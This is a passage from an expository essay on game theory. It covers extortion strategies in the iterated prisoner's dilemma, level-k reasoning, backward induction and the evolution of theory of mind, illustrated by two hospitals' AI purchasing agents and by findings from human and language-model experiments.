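*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simple proof that the rule works. Over a long game, Hill's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or keep falling, so the adjustments must average zero. Each adjustment is Hill's surplus minus three times Lake's, all divided by 26. That difference must also average zero, so Hill's average surplus is three times Lake's, whatever Lake's agent does.

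If Lake's agent always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Hill's agent switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and switches back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Hill averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points. Lake averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Hill's surplus is 30/11 and Lake's is 10/11.

Lake's agent can hold Hill's score down only by lowering its own score. The next table shows both scores when Lake's agent cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds.

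| Lake cooperates | Lake's score | Hill's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In any single week, Lake would still gain by over-ordering, but that makes Hill's agent less likely to hold back the week after. The chance drops from 11/13 to 1/2 if Hill's agent held back this week, and from 7/26 to 0 if it over-ordered. As long as Hill's agent sticks to its rule, full cooperation is a best response for Lake. Tit-for-tat does no better than constant defection here, because it gives both players the same score, and the only equal score Hill's rule allows is 1 each.

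An extorter can usefully demand only so much. With a multiple of χ, the extorter scores (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) points against a fully cooperative partner, and the partner scores (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). If the multiple is 5, the extorter gets 3.94 and the partner gets 1.59. As the multiple grows, the extorter's score approaches 4.33, but the partner's falls towards 1, which it could get by defecting every time, so it has less and less to gain by cooperating.

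*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) points out that game theorists already knew about unequal equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The new discovery was a simple class of rules under which a player never earns less than the partner. The player needs to remember only the previous round and doesn't have to predict the partner's next move. If the player models the partner at all, it is earlier, when judging whether the partner will give in.

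### When it pays to refuse

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. One, the "evolutionary" player, adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering why the extorter plays as it does. They simulated such a partner improving its score in small steps against an extorter with a multiple of 5. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully and the extorter got its maximum score.

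The other kind of partner has a theory of mind, which here means only that it realises the extorter could change its strategy in response. For this partner, the repeated game becomes an ultimatum game. The extorter has proposed an unfair split, and the partner can refuse by defecting, which hurts both, in the hope of a better offer.

By refusing, Lake loses about 0.91 points a round and Hill loses about 2.73. If Hill's agent gives in and both sides then cooperate, Lake earns 1.09 points a round more than it did under extortion, so it would recover the losses from ten rounds of refusal within nine rounds of cooperation. If Hill's agent never gives in, Lake doesn't recover those points. Press and Dyson call resistance futile against an extorter that has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch".

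So theory of mind helps the partner only if the extorter responds to what the partner does. An extorter that expects resistance might prefer to make itself unable to respond, provided the partner knows it can't. In the hospital example, much would depend on whether Hill's agent was still learning or was running a rule that nobody at Hill ever reviewed. Lake's agent might struggle to tell which from Hill's orders alone.

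Two players who both understand these strategies can also use related rules that let each fix the other's score. If Hill's agent cooperates with probabilities of 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 after CC, CD, DC and DD, Lake averages exactly 3 points whatever it does. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result, Press proposes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score at 3 but may lower it for a while if its own score drops. The threat of a lower score is necessary because a player could otherwise break the treaty without losing points. If Lake's agent always defected against the rule above, Lake would still average 3 points, while Hill would average only half a point.

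Extortion is often not the most profitable way to use knowledge of a partner, either. A player who knows that its partner will cooperate unconditionally can earn 5 points a round by always defecting, compared with 3.73 by extortion. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) generated 1,000 random pairs of opponents who remember only the previous round. For each pair, they looked for the best strategy with the same memory limit for a player who knows exactly how both opponents behave but must use one strategy against both. The best strategy was sometimes close to the family that includes extortion, but often well outside it.

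Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a single opponent who remembers only one round. But Glynatsi and Knight found that, with two opponents, a player who also remembered each opponent's first two moves never did worse than the best one-round strategy and often did better. The early moves presumably help the player tell which opponent it is facing.

Hilbe and colleagues point out that once the partner is cooperating fully, the extorter is tempted to defect all the time, and a partner that is still learning would then stop cooperating. The extorter therefore has to stick to its strategy. Extortion also depends on meeting partners who give in, and it does poorly in large evolving populations, where extorters increasingly meet each other and end up in mutual defection.

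### People facing an extorter

In an early laboratory test by Hilbe and others, people played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told their partner was a program. They cooperated half as often with an extortionate program as with a generous one, so the generous program earned more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that people needed longer to learn and might react differently if they knew their partner was a machine.

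They tested both ideas with 256 students, divided into eight groups of 32. Each student played either an extortionate or a generous program, for 60 or 500 rounds, and either knew or did not know that the partner was a computer. The extortionate program was designed to earn a surplus three times the human player's, although its chances of cooperating (9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0) differed from those worked out above. The generous program always cooperated after its partner cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after its partner defected.

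| | Students knew it was a computer | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generous program earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate program earned more | Generous program earned more |

In the long games with informed students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. The students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 percent in the first hundred rounds to 76 percent in the last hundred. No other group facing extortion showed a significant rise. By the end, these students cooperated with the extortionate program about as often as others did with the generous one.

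The enforced relation between the scores implies that the students facing extortion averaged about 1.65 points, while those facing generosity averaged about 2.75. Over the whole game, the extorters averaged slightly less than the 3 points that two steady cooperators would each receive. Their average rose above 3 only late in the game, reaching 3.13 over the last 60 rounds, though half of the individual extorters averaged more than 3 over the whole game.

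Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. The informed students may also have reasoned that a program would not give in, however long they held out. Under Press and Dyson's theory, resisting such an opponent is futile. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for dealings with AI agents, because a language model may change its behaviour when a partner refuses to go along with it. Someone who gives in to such an agent because "it's only a computer" could miss a better deal.

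### When deeper reasoning backfires

Wagner and colleagues warned that an agent that reasons too deeply about a cooperative partner may see harm that isn't there. Alon and colleagues produced a version of this error, which they call over-mentalising, in their ultimatum game. Their level-3 receiver was good at catching level-2 senders, but did worse than a level-1 receiver against simpler senders.

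With a truly random sender, the level-3 receiver's main disadvantage was delay. It accounts for the possibility that a level-2 sender is pretending to be random, so it needs more evidence to conclude that a sender really is random. The level-3 receiver took about five rounds on average to identify a random sender, compared with two for a level-1 receiver.

A simple self-interested sender, which opens with an offer near zero, caused a more lasting mistake. The receiver rules out a level-2 sender pretending to be random, because that sender would open higher. The only other type it considers is a truly random sender, so it accepts nearly everything. But the simple sender improves its offers only when the receiver rejects them, so the receiver never sees the improvement that would show its belief to be wrong. A level-1 receiver rejects the early offers and can push later ones up to half the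 money.

Alon and colleagues propose the model as a possible mechanism for paranoia, though this receiver is more helpless than hostile. When the researchers made all the players' choices much noisier, the level-3 receiver stopped suspecting a plot because it took random offers for clumsy play by a harmless sender.

The mistake comes from assuming that an opponent is always exactly one level below. A receiver that assigned some probability to every lower level, as in the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, might avoid it but would need much more computation. GPT-5 apparently made no such fixed assumption in rock-paper-scissors, since it adjusted its play to programs at three different levels.

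### A defence for the shallower player

A player can notice that its model of the other player is wrong without having a better one. If Lake's agent expects to end each month with 200 spare boxes of gloves and keeps ending with 50, its model of Hill's agent is probably wrong. Alon and colleagues turned this idea into a defence for the level-1 receiver.

The receiver runs two checks on every type of sender on its list. The first compresses the sender's offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, to compare them with the sequences that type would typically produce. A sequence with many repeated offers shrinks more than a random one, so a sender who claims to be random but keeps making the same low offer stands out. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with the range it would expect from that type.

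If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the receiver concludes that its model doesn't cover its opponent and stops using the model to choose its moves. It rejects every later offer, much like a grim-trigger player, which costs both players money. The level-2 sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows about the threat before it makes its first offer.

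In the setting that Alon and colleagues highlight, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. They also tested it in a zero-sum game where a level-2 player tries to bluff a level-3 opponent. Without the defence, the opponent sees through the bluff and wins 2 points a round. With it, the level-2 player notices that its opponent's moves don't fit any level-1 player, and switches to the move whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Both players then earn nothing.

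A fairer ratio does not always leave the receiver better off. Under some settings, the defence cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no defence. Strict settings also raised false alarms about senders that really were random, so the receiver rejected offers from a sender that had never tried to deceive it and could not respond to the punishment. No setting was best against every type of sender. A sender that insisted on keeping half the money took part only when the checks were lenient, because stricter checks would have required offers that were not worthwhile for it.

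A deeper player can also adapt to the defence. The simulated sender knew exactly how the checks worked, so it could calculate how much deception they would allow. It still pretended to be random, but it varied its offers enough to pass the compression check and gave the receiver just enough to keep total earnings within the expected range. When staying within the limits was no longer profitable, it set off the alarm and let the game end. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The checks made deception less profitable but did not stop it. A receiver that chose its limits at random and kept them secret would be harder to plan around, but Alon and colleagues tested only fixed limits.

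## Can cooperation last between players who can each predict the other?

If Lake upgrades its purchasing agent too, each agent can predict the other about equally well, and neither can rely on fooling the other. Whether they keep ordering only what their wards need then depends largely on whether their dealings have a known end date and how confidently each predicts what the other will do.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

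Suppose both agents play grim trigger, and each round has a probability δ of being followed by another. This is the continuation probability. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect 3 points now, 3δ from the next round, 3δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

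3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

The hospitals' δ of 0.7 is well above the threshold of 1/2. A harsher punishment wouldn't lower the threshold, because an agent can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. Milder punishments require a higher δ. Two tit-for-tat players need at least 2/3, since a player who defects once can get back to cooperation after one bad round. If δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the hospitals could still take turns over-ordering, but they would average only about 2.5 points each per round.

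Prediction supports this equilibrium, because each agent foresees the punishment. But an agent that predicts well also recognizes empty threats, so its partner must be willing to carry out the punishment. Grim trigger works because defecting is the best response once each agent expects the other to defect forever. However, the hospitals' agents can exchange messages, and after a few bad weeks both would gain by agreeing to start afresh. If Hill's agent predicts that Lake's would accept such an offer, it has less to fear from defecting.

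Steady cooperation is one of many possible outcomes. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average scores in which each gets more than the minimum the other can hold them to. In the hospitals' game, that minimum is 1 point, so steady cooperation at 3 points each qualifies, but so does the split of 3.73 and 1.91 between an extorter and its victim. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that for two players the theorem holds even if players punish only when it is in their own interest. In the proof, the players punish any deviation for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed pattern.

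The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over another. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, even when players can use contracts or mediators, as Tewolde and colleagues point out. Accurate prediction can therefore sustain mutual defection as firmly as cooperation. If Hill's agent correctly predicts that Lake's will always defect, it should always defect too, which makes Lake's matching prediction correct as well.

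Deeper reasoning can still favour cooperation when players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose a level-0 player picks at random from always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. With the hospitals' payoffs and a δ of 0.7, a level-1 player expects 7.4 points from grim trigger or tit-for-tat and 6 from always defecting, so it chooses one of the cooperative strategies. A level-2 player expects its partner to do the same, so it has even more to gain by cooperating. Only level-0 players choose to always defect, whereas in a single round every level above 0 defects. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, credit Castagnetti and Proto with noticing this pattern in another repeated prisoner's dilemma.

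Gill and Rosokha also looked for these levels in people. In their experiment, 394 students played 25 repeated games with a δ of 0.75. Before each game, they chose one of ten strategies, and in the first and last games they also estimated how common each strategy was among the other players. In the first game, 15 percent of students made choices and held beliefs that fitted only level 1, 20 percent fitted only level 2, and 35 percent fitted both. In the last game, the figures were 8, 33 and 26 percent. These shares are approximate, because the researchers chose the margin of error that placed the most students in exactly one level. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2, but their scores did not predict how much they cooperated.

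*Communication, credibility and negotiation using a cognitive hierarchy model* reports something similar in artificial agents that could send each other promises and threats. Once an agent assigned a high enough probability to its partner being sophisticated, its best policy was to disclose its intentions truthfully. Under the same policy, the agent still looked for weaknesses in other agents and exploited them.

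### Ten rounds with a known end

Suppose the hospitals' arrangement with the wholesaler ends after exactly ten weeks. In week 10, nobody can retaliate later, so both agents over-order. Since they will do that whatever happens in week 9, neither has a reason to hold back in week 9 either, and the same argument applies to week 8 and every week before it. Solving a game this way, from its last move back to its first, is called backward induction. By this reasoning, both agents over-order from the start and earn 10 points each, although they could have earned 30.

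Backward induction applies only if the players know when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their own earlier account on this point. Their language models cooperated at rates of 89 to 95 percent through all fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. But the prompt never said how long the game would last, so the cooperation doesn't show that the models failed at backward induction.

Level-k reasoning breaks the argument into separate steps. The table shows a player's total score over ten rounds, by the round in which it starts to defect. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, assume that a level-0 player plays tit-for-tat, but the scores are the same if it plays grim trigger. The level-1 partner retaliates against early defection just as the level-0 partner does.

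| Player defects from | Against level 0 | Against level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 27 |
| Round 10 | 32 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Round 8 | 28 | 28 |

A level-1 player follows the best plan against a level-0 partner, which is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, earning 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. A level-2 player expects this and defects one round earlier, earning 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. In general, a level-k player defects from round 11 − k. Two level-k players therefore cooperate for 10 − k rounds and earn 30 − 2k points each, so two level-10 players never cooperate.

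This is the clearest case of a depth threshold, because cooperation disappears exactly when the players' depth of reasoning reaches the number of rounds. Cooperation declines gradually up to that point, and in a longer game it can persist at greater depths. Two level-3 players would cooperate in seven rounds of a 10-round game and in 97 rounds of a 100-round game.

As in the guessing game, a player does best by reasoning only one step further than its partner. Against a level-1 partner, a level-2 player earns 30 points and the partner 25. A level-10 player would earn only 14 against the same partner, who would get 9. For this reason, players in Ho and Su's model reason as deeply as their beliefs about others warrant, rather than as deeply as they can. They go deeper after meeting partners who defect earlier than expected.

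In this model, cooperation unravels slowly with experience, because each level takes about twice as long to disappear as the one before. If players give their first guess about others the same weight as one observed game, it can take 511 ten-round games before everyone defects from the start. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) also found in simulations that cooperation could last for long periods before defectors eventually wiped it out.

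Ho and Su tested their model on human data from a related game, the centipede game. Two players take turns deciding whether to take 80 percent of a pot of money, which ends the game, or to pass and let the pot double. By backward induction, the first player should take the money immediately. Only about 6 percent of people did, and many waited until roughly halfway through the game. But Ho and Su also cite a study in which many chess players took the money immediately when they faced equally sophisticated chess players. This fits the idea that cooperation depends on how deeply players expect their partners to reason, though chess players may differ from other people in many ways.

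People typically still cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Some of the 25 language models in that study cooperated in most final rounds.

### A small doubt about the partner

Backward induction rules out cooperation only if both players are rational and their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that cooperation can return if this common knowledge is even slightly incomplete.

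A simplified version shows why. Hill's agent assigns probability q to Lake's agent playing tit-for-tat and 1 − q to it always defecting. It considers two plans for the ten weeks. One is to defect throughout. The other is to cooperate in the first week, continue for as long as Lake's agent cooperates, and defect in the last week.

| Hill's plan | Lake plays tit-for-tat | Lake always defects |
|---|---|---|
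| Cooperate until the last week | 32 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

By starting with cooperation, Hill's agent risks 1 point for a chance to gain 18. This is worth it if 18q ≥ 1 − q, so q must be at least 1/19, or about 5 percent. In a game of n rounds, the possible gain is 2n − 2 points and the condition is

q ≥ 1/(2n − 1)

For two rounds the required probability is 1/3, and for a hundred it is about 0.5 percent.

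In Kreps and colleagues' own model, a partner who isn't a tit-for-tat player is rational and self-interested, which helps cooperation further. If such a partner defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, it reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, and backward induction then leads both players to defect from that point on. It therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat until near the end.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the hospitals' payoffs and a 5 percent chance of a tit-for-tat partner, their formula implies that nobody defects until about 120 rounds remain, in any equilibrium that the players could not both improve on. This guarantees about 880 rounds of cooperation in a 1,000-round game, but none in a ten-round game. Kreps and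 colleagues note that the true limit is lower than their formula suggests.

The doubt can also be about what the partner knows, rather than its type. Suppose Lake's agent knows that Hill's is only imitating tit-for-tat. Hill's agent knows it has been found out, but Lake's isn't sure that Hill's knows. Both then still have a reason to keep up the pretence, with Hill's agent playing tit-for-tat and Lake's acting as if it were fooled. Two agents can know a great deal about each other and still cooperate for most of a long game. The level-k players lost their cooperation round by round because each was certain of its partner's exact level.

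Only some kinds of doubt help, however. If Hill's agent thinks Lake's might be an unconditional cooperator, it has no reason to hold back from defecting, since such a partner would never retaliate. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a tiny doubt can support any outcome the folk theorem allows, depending on the kind of irrational partner the players have in mind. The good outcome in Kreps and colleagues' model therefore depends on players suspecting that their partner might play tit-for-tat. That suspicion seems plausible for people. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. For AI agents, the plausibility of the suspicion would depend on how developers had trained them and on what other agents knew about that training.

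Players can also cooperate when they are slightly unsure how long the game will last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that this is possible even if they always know the number of rounds to within one and nearly always know it exactly.

### Players that cannot count to the end

Cooperation can also survive because the players are too simple to undermine it. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Abraham Neyman, 1985) models players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

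An automaton needs ten states to cooperate with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and then defect in the tenth, because it has to count the rounds. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state before the last round and go on cooperating. Suppose two automata, each limited to nine states, play grim trigger for ten rounds. The best deviation available to either is to defect from round 9, which earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, the same as full cooperation. Neither gains by changing its strategy, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has a known end.

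Neyman's result also covers larger cases. In a long enough game, the players can come close to the full cooperative payoff even with many more states than rounds, as long as the number of states grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. In a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman adds that they can no longer do so if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds at a high enough rate.

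The result is little reassurance about language models. If the prompt for Hill's agent includes the fact that this is week 10 of 10, the agent can defect in the last week without counting the weeks.

### How much prediction does defection require?

In some games a player can defect without predicting what its partner will do, while in others it defects only after several steps of reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues chose some of their games partly because of this difference.

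| Game | What makes full defection the best choice |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | The payoffs alone |
| Trust game, as investor | Expecting the trustee to keep the money |
| Traveller's dilemma, $2 to $5 | Three steps of undercutting, down to $2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Ten steps, if level 0 plays grim trigger |
| Stag hunt | Expecting the partner to defect |

In this version of the trust game, an investor decides once whether to invest, and a trustee decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, each gets 10 points. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the trustee gets 20. An investor who doesn't invest gets 6 if the trustee would have shared and 4 otherwise. The trustee always earns more by not sharing, so it can defect without predicting anything, but the investor's best choice depends on how likely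 the trustee is to share. If the trustee shares with probability p, investing earns 10p on average and refusing earns 4 + 2p, so the investor should invest if p is at least 1/2.

In the traveller's dilemma, naming $4 instead of $5 never costs a player anything. Going below $4 earns a player more only if the partner is likely to undercut as well.

An accurate prediction can also make cooperation worthwhile. A trustee who is bound to share, and whose investor can tell, gets 10 points, while a trustee whom the investor expects to keep the money gets only 4. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) argues that human honesty may have evolved for this reason. Once the investment has been made, sharing leaves the trustee with less, but being committed to share can leave the trustee better off overall because it changes the investor's choice.

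In a stag hunt, neither player needs to be committed. Suppose the wholesaler charges a penalty for large orders, so that over-ordering while Lake holds back earns Hill 2 points instead of 5. If Lake's agent holds back with probability p, Hill's agent earns 3p by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by over-ordering, so holding back is better when p is above 1/2. The best response is now to make the same choice as the other player, so players at every higher level cooperate if level-0 players cooperate and defect if they defect.

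A player may therefore defect in a stag hunt because it predicts poorly or because it is cautious. Tewolde and colleagues report that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble finding and playing the better equilibrium in this game. Too much strategic insight is unlikely to be the cause.

Defection alone is therefore not evidence of strategic modelling, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gill and Rosokha point out that one person may always defect because they think others pick strategies at random, and another because they expect everyone else to defect. A program that ignores its partner would make the same choice. A player that timed its defection to suit its partner would be better evidence. In the ten-round game, it would defect from round 9 against a partner it expected to start defecting in round 10, and from round 8 against one it expected to start in round 9.

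## Does selection favour players who model others, and do they cooperate more?

So far, each player's depth of reasoning has been given in advance, but some person or process must select the players. Suppose a thousand hospitals buy gloves in pairs, with a new partner every year. At year's end, each hospital compares its results with another's and may switch to that hospital's purchasing agent. It is more likely to switch if the other agent earned more. Profitable agents therefore spread, even if nobody understands why they do well.

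Evolutionary game theory studies processes like this. In its simplest version, the replicator equation, a strategy's share x of the population changes at the rate

x × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

A strategy's payoff depends on which other strategies are present, so it may do well when rare and badly when common. Most researchers who have used this method to study theory of mind wanted to explain human evolution.

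### Being right without being smart

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) has players of different levels of smartness compete. A dumb player always makes the same move. A smart-1 player knows how common each kind of dumb player is and chooses a best response. A smart-2 player also knows what the smart-1 players will do, and so on.

In some games, repeated reasoning rules out every move but one. Players who act by habit die out if they make any other move, but those who happen to make the right one earn as much as the smartest players, and both survive. As Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that defects by habit does as well as one that reasons ten levels deep. If maintaining the ability to reason further also lowers a player's payoff, the smartest types disappear.

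One objection is that Stahl's players face the same game forever. Stahl replies that a dumb player could have a separate habit for each game. But with two moves per game, ten games already allow 1,024 possible sets of habits, and a hundred games allow more than 10³⁰, so the right set may never appear. Stahl suggests that sorting games into a few broad classes might be enough, which seems optimistic for an agent that keeps meeting new suppliers and new contracts.

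Mohlin (2009) also let depths of reasoning compete, and found that under plausible assumptions several fairly unsophisticated types survive side by side.

### Working out how deep the other player is

Stahl's smart players know the make-up of the population, but the players in *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) have to learn about one particular opponent over many rounds. A level-0 player estimates how often the opponent makes each move, which is more than the level-0 player in the guessing game does. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent learns in this way and tries to predict what it has learned. A level-2 player doesn't know whether it faces level 0 or level 1. It makes a prediction for each case, weights the two by how likely each level seems, and shifts the weights towards the level that better explains the opponent's moves. Players at higher levels consider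 more possible levels for their opponent.

Players from levels 0 to 4 played two games against each other. In hide-and-seek, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to match but prefer different options. Hill and Lake would be in this position if they could get a bulk discount by using the same wholesaler but each preferred a different one.

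In hide-and-seek, the deeper player won on average. The shallower types died out in order, leaving only level 4, the deepest included. Habits don't help in this game because an opponent can exploit them. However, a player gained less against opponents far below its level than against those just below it. Devaine and colleagues attribute this to the deeper player having more possible explanations to tell apart, which makes its predictions less accurate.

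In the battle of the sexes, evolution left a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Two level-0 players coordinated badly, as did two level-1 players, presumably because identical learners tend to switch at the same moment. Level-1 players with higher-level partners did best. Two level-2 players also did well. One came to believe that its partner was at level 0 and the other that its partner was at level 1, and these mistaken beliefs made them behave differently enough to coordinate.

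When players met in both games, those at levels 1 and 2 prevailed once the battle of the sexes made up a large enough share of the encounters. Longer games lowered the share needed. Selection therefore doesn't always favour deeper reasoning, even when it carries no penalty.

Devaine and colleagues call the battle of the sexes cooperative, but a player who can foresee its partner's choice in that game has no temptation to cheat. They note that in the prisoner's dilemma their players defect at every level of modelling. Their result therefore supports a link between modelling others and coordinating with them, but not one between modelling others and resisting the temptation to cheat.

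### Cooperation by mistake

In the centipede game, players take turns either to take most of a growing pot or to pass, so they do face a temptation to take it. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) used a version with four steps and a starting pot of 0.50.

| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
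| Second player takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First player takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Second player takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

In earlier evolutionary models where players did not reason about others, strong selection led the first player to take at once, the same result as backward induction.

Lenaerts and colleagues gave each player a prior belief, t, and a reasoning depth, k. The belief is the earliest step at which players take, from 1 to 5, where 5 means never. The depth is the number of reasoning steps, from 0 to 4, which makes 25 strategies in total. A player with t = 3 and k = 2 thinks, "My partner expects me to take from step 3, so they will take from step 2, so I should take from step 1." At each step of this reasoning, the player may make an error that moves the conclusion one step earlier or later in the game.

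The 25 strategies competed in a population of 500, in which players tended to copy those who earned more. The researchers then looked for the error rate and strength of selection that best reproduced how people had played in an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey. The best fit had an error rate of 0.19 and fairly weak selection. A player would copy someone who had earned one unit more with a probability of 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for someone who had earned the same. The most common depth was two steps, although there was no penalty for extra steps.

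Errors matter so much because of the payoffs. A first player who passes at step 1 risks 0.20 for a chance to gain at least 1.20, so passing is worthwhile if the probability that the partner will also pass is above one in seven. The same threshold applies at steps 2 and 3. Backward induction relies on the partner being nearly certain to take, and in a population that often reasons badly, the partner is not.

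Lenaerts and colleagues studied a contest between two strategies. Immediate takers take at once without reasoning. Optimists start from the belief that nobody ever takes, then reason three steps, and usually take about halfway through. With an error rate of 0.06 or less, the immediate takers always won. Between 0.06 and 0.12, either strategy could win, but the immediate takers won from more starting mixtures of the two. Above 0.12, the optimists had the advantage.

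This optimism results partly from the model's design. Reasoning moves a player towards taking earlier, so a player who reasons and still waits must have started with an optimistic belief. The main result also depends on modelling choices. The researchers tried three reasoning procedures and concentrated on the one that fitted best. With the other two, the best fits favoured players who reasoned one step or not at all, and strong selection brought back immediate taking. Early taking also won when the pot stayed the same size.

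In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) modelled competition between players who made different kinds of error. Some erred in either direction, some only towards taking later, and some only towards taking earlier. The wishful players, who erred towards later and larger payoffs, did best, and players who always took immediately died out. Under one setting, about 60 percent wishful reasoners could coexist with 40 percent who did not reason and held out for the largest payoff.

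This model gave an error rate of 0.06 instead of 0.19 when fitted to McKelvey and Palfrey's data, so neither figure measures how often people reason badly. At 0.06, wishful players still made up over 60 percent of the population under strong selection. The two models therefore differ in how much error cooperation needs, but in both, players cooperate because they misjudge their partners in a profitable way. An AI developer who trained out these errors could also remove the cooperation.

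### Cooperating with one's own kind

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built a player that cooperates because of what it correctly infers about its partner. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action that maximises

own payoff + partner's payoff × B

where B is its current belief, from 0 to 1, that the partner follows this same rule. If B is near 1, it treats the partner's gains as its own. If B is near 0, it is selfish. B starts at 0.5, and after every move the player updates it by Bayes' rule.

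Suppose Alice and Bob take turns to decide whether to pay 1 point to give the other 3. A reciprocator gives if 3B is greater than 1, so if B is above one third. Suppose also that 2.5 percent of moves are accidents, and that a partner who isn't a reciprocator is equally likely to be selfish or an altruist who always gives. Bob, a reciprocator, would then form these beliefs about Alice:

| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
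|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice gives | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Alice refuses | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| Alice refuses after Bob refused | 66% | 1% | 33% |

Bob needs a theory of mind to judge Alice's move in the last two rows. She refuses in both, but if Bob has just refused, a reciprocator in her place would think he was selfish and refuse too. Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him to see that her refusal may be justified.

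This could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by having each player work out what an outside observer would believe after seeing every move both players saw, so a reciprocator can recognise a partner that is as sophisticated as itself. The players in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game could not do this.

The reciprocator first competed with selfish and altruistic players in a population of ten. Every encounter was a new, randomly generated game, so no player could rely on a habit. Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met for at least three rounds, and in nine-round games they did so as long as fewer than 30 percent of moves were accidents. They could also spread when no pair met twice, if others saw enough of their encounters. But selfish players took over once observers misread 7.5 percent of moves, probably because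 the shortcut assumes that everyone has seen the same thing.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reciprocator competed against always defecting, always cooperating, tit-for-tat, a more generous version of tit-for-tat, two other forgiving rules, and an extortion strategy with a multiple of 2. The reciprocator was the most common strategy in nearly every setting tested. Always defecting won when games were very short, accidents were very frequent or the gains from cooperation were very small. Average payoffs were higher wherever reciprocators prevailed, so here selection favoured a player who models others and cooperates more.

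But the cooperation depends on goodwill as well as modelling. Players following the rule are willing to value a partner's payoff, and theory of mind lets them direct that goodwill to partners who return it. The selfish rivals also never planned ahead, so none of them gave early in order to be trusted later.

### Could an imitator fool it?

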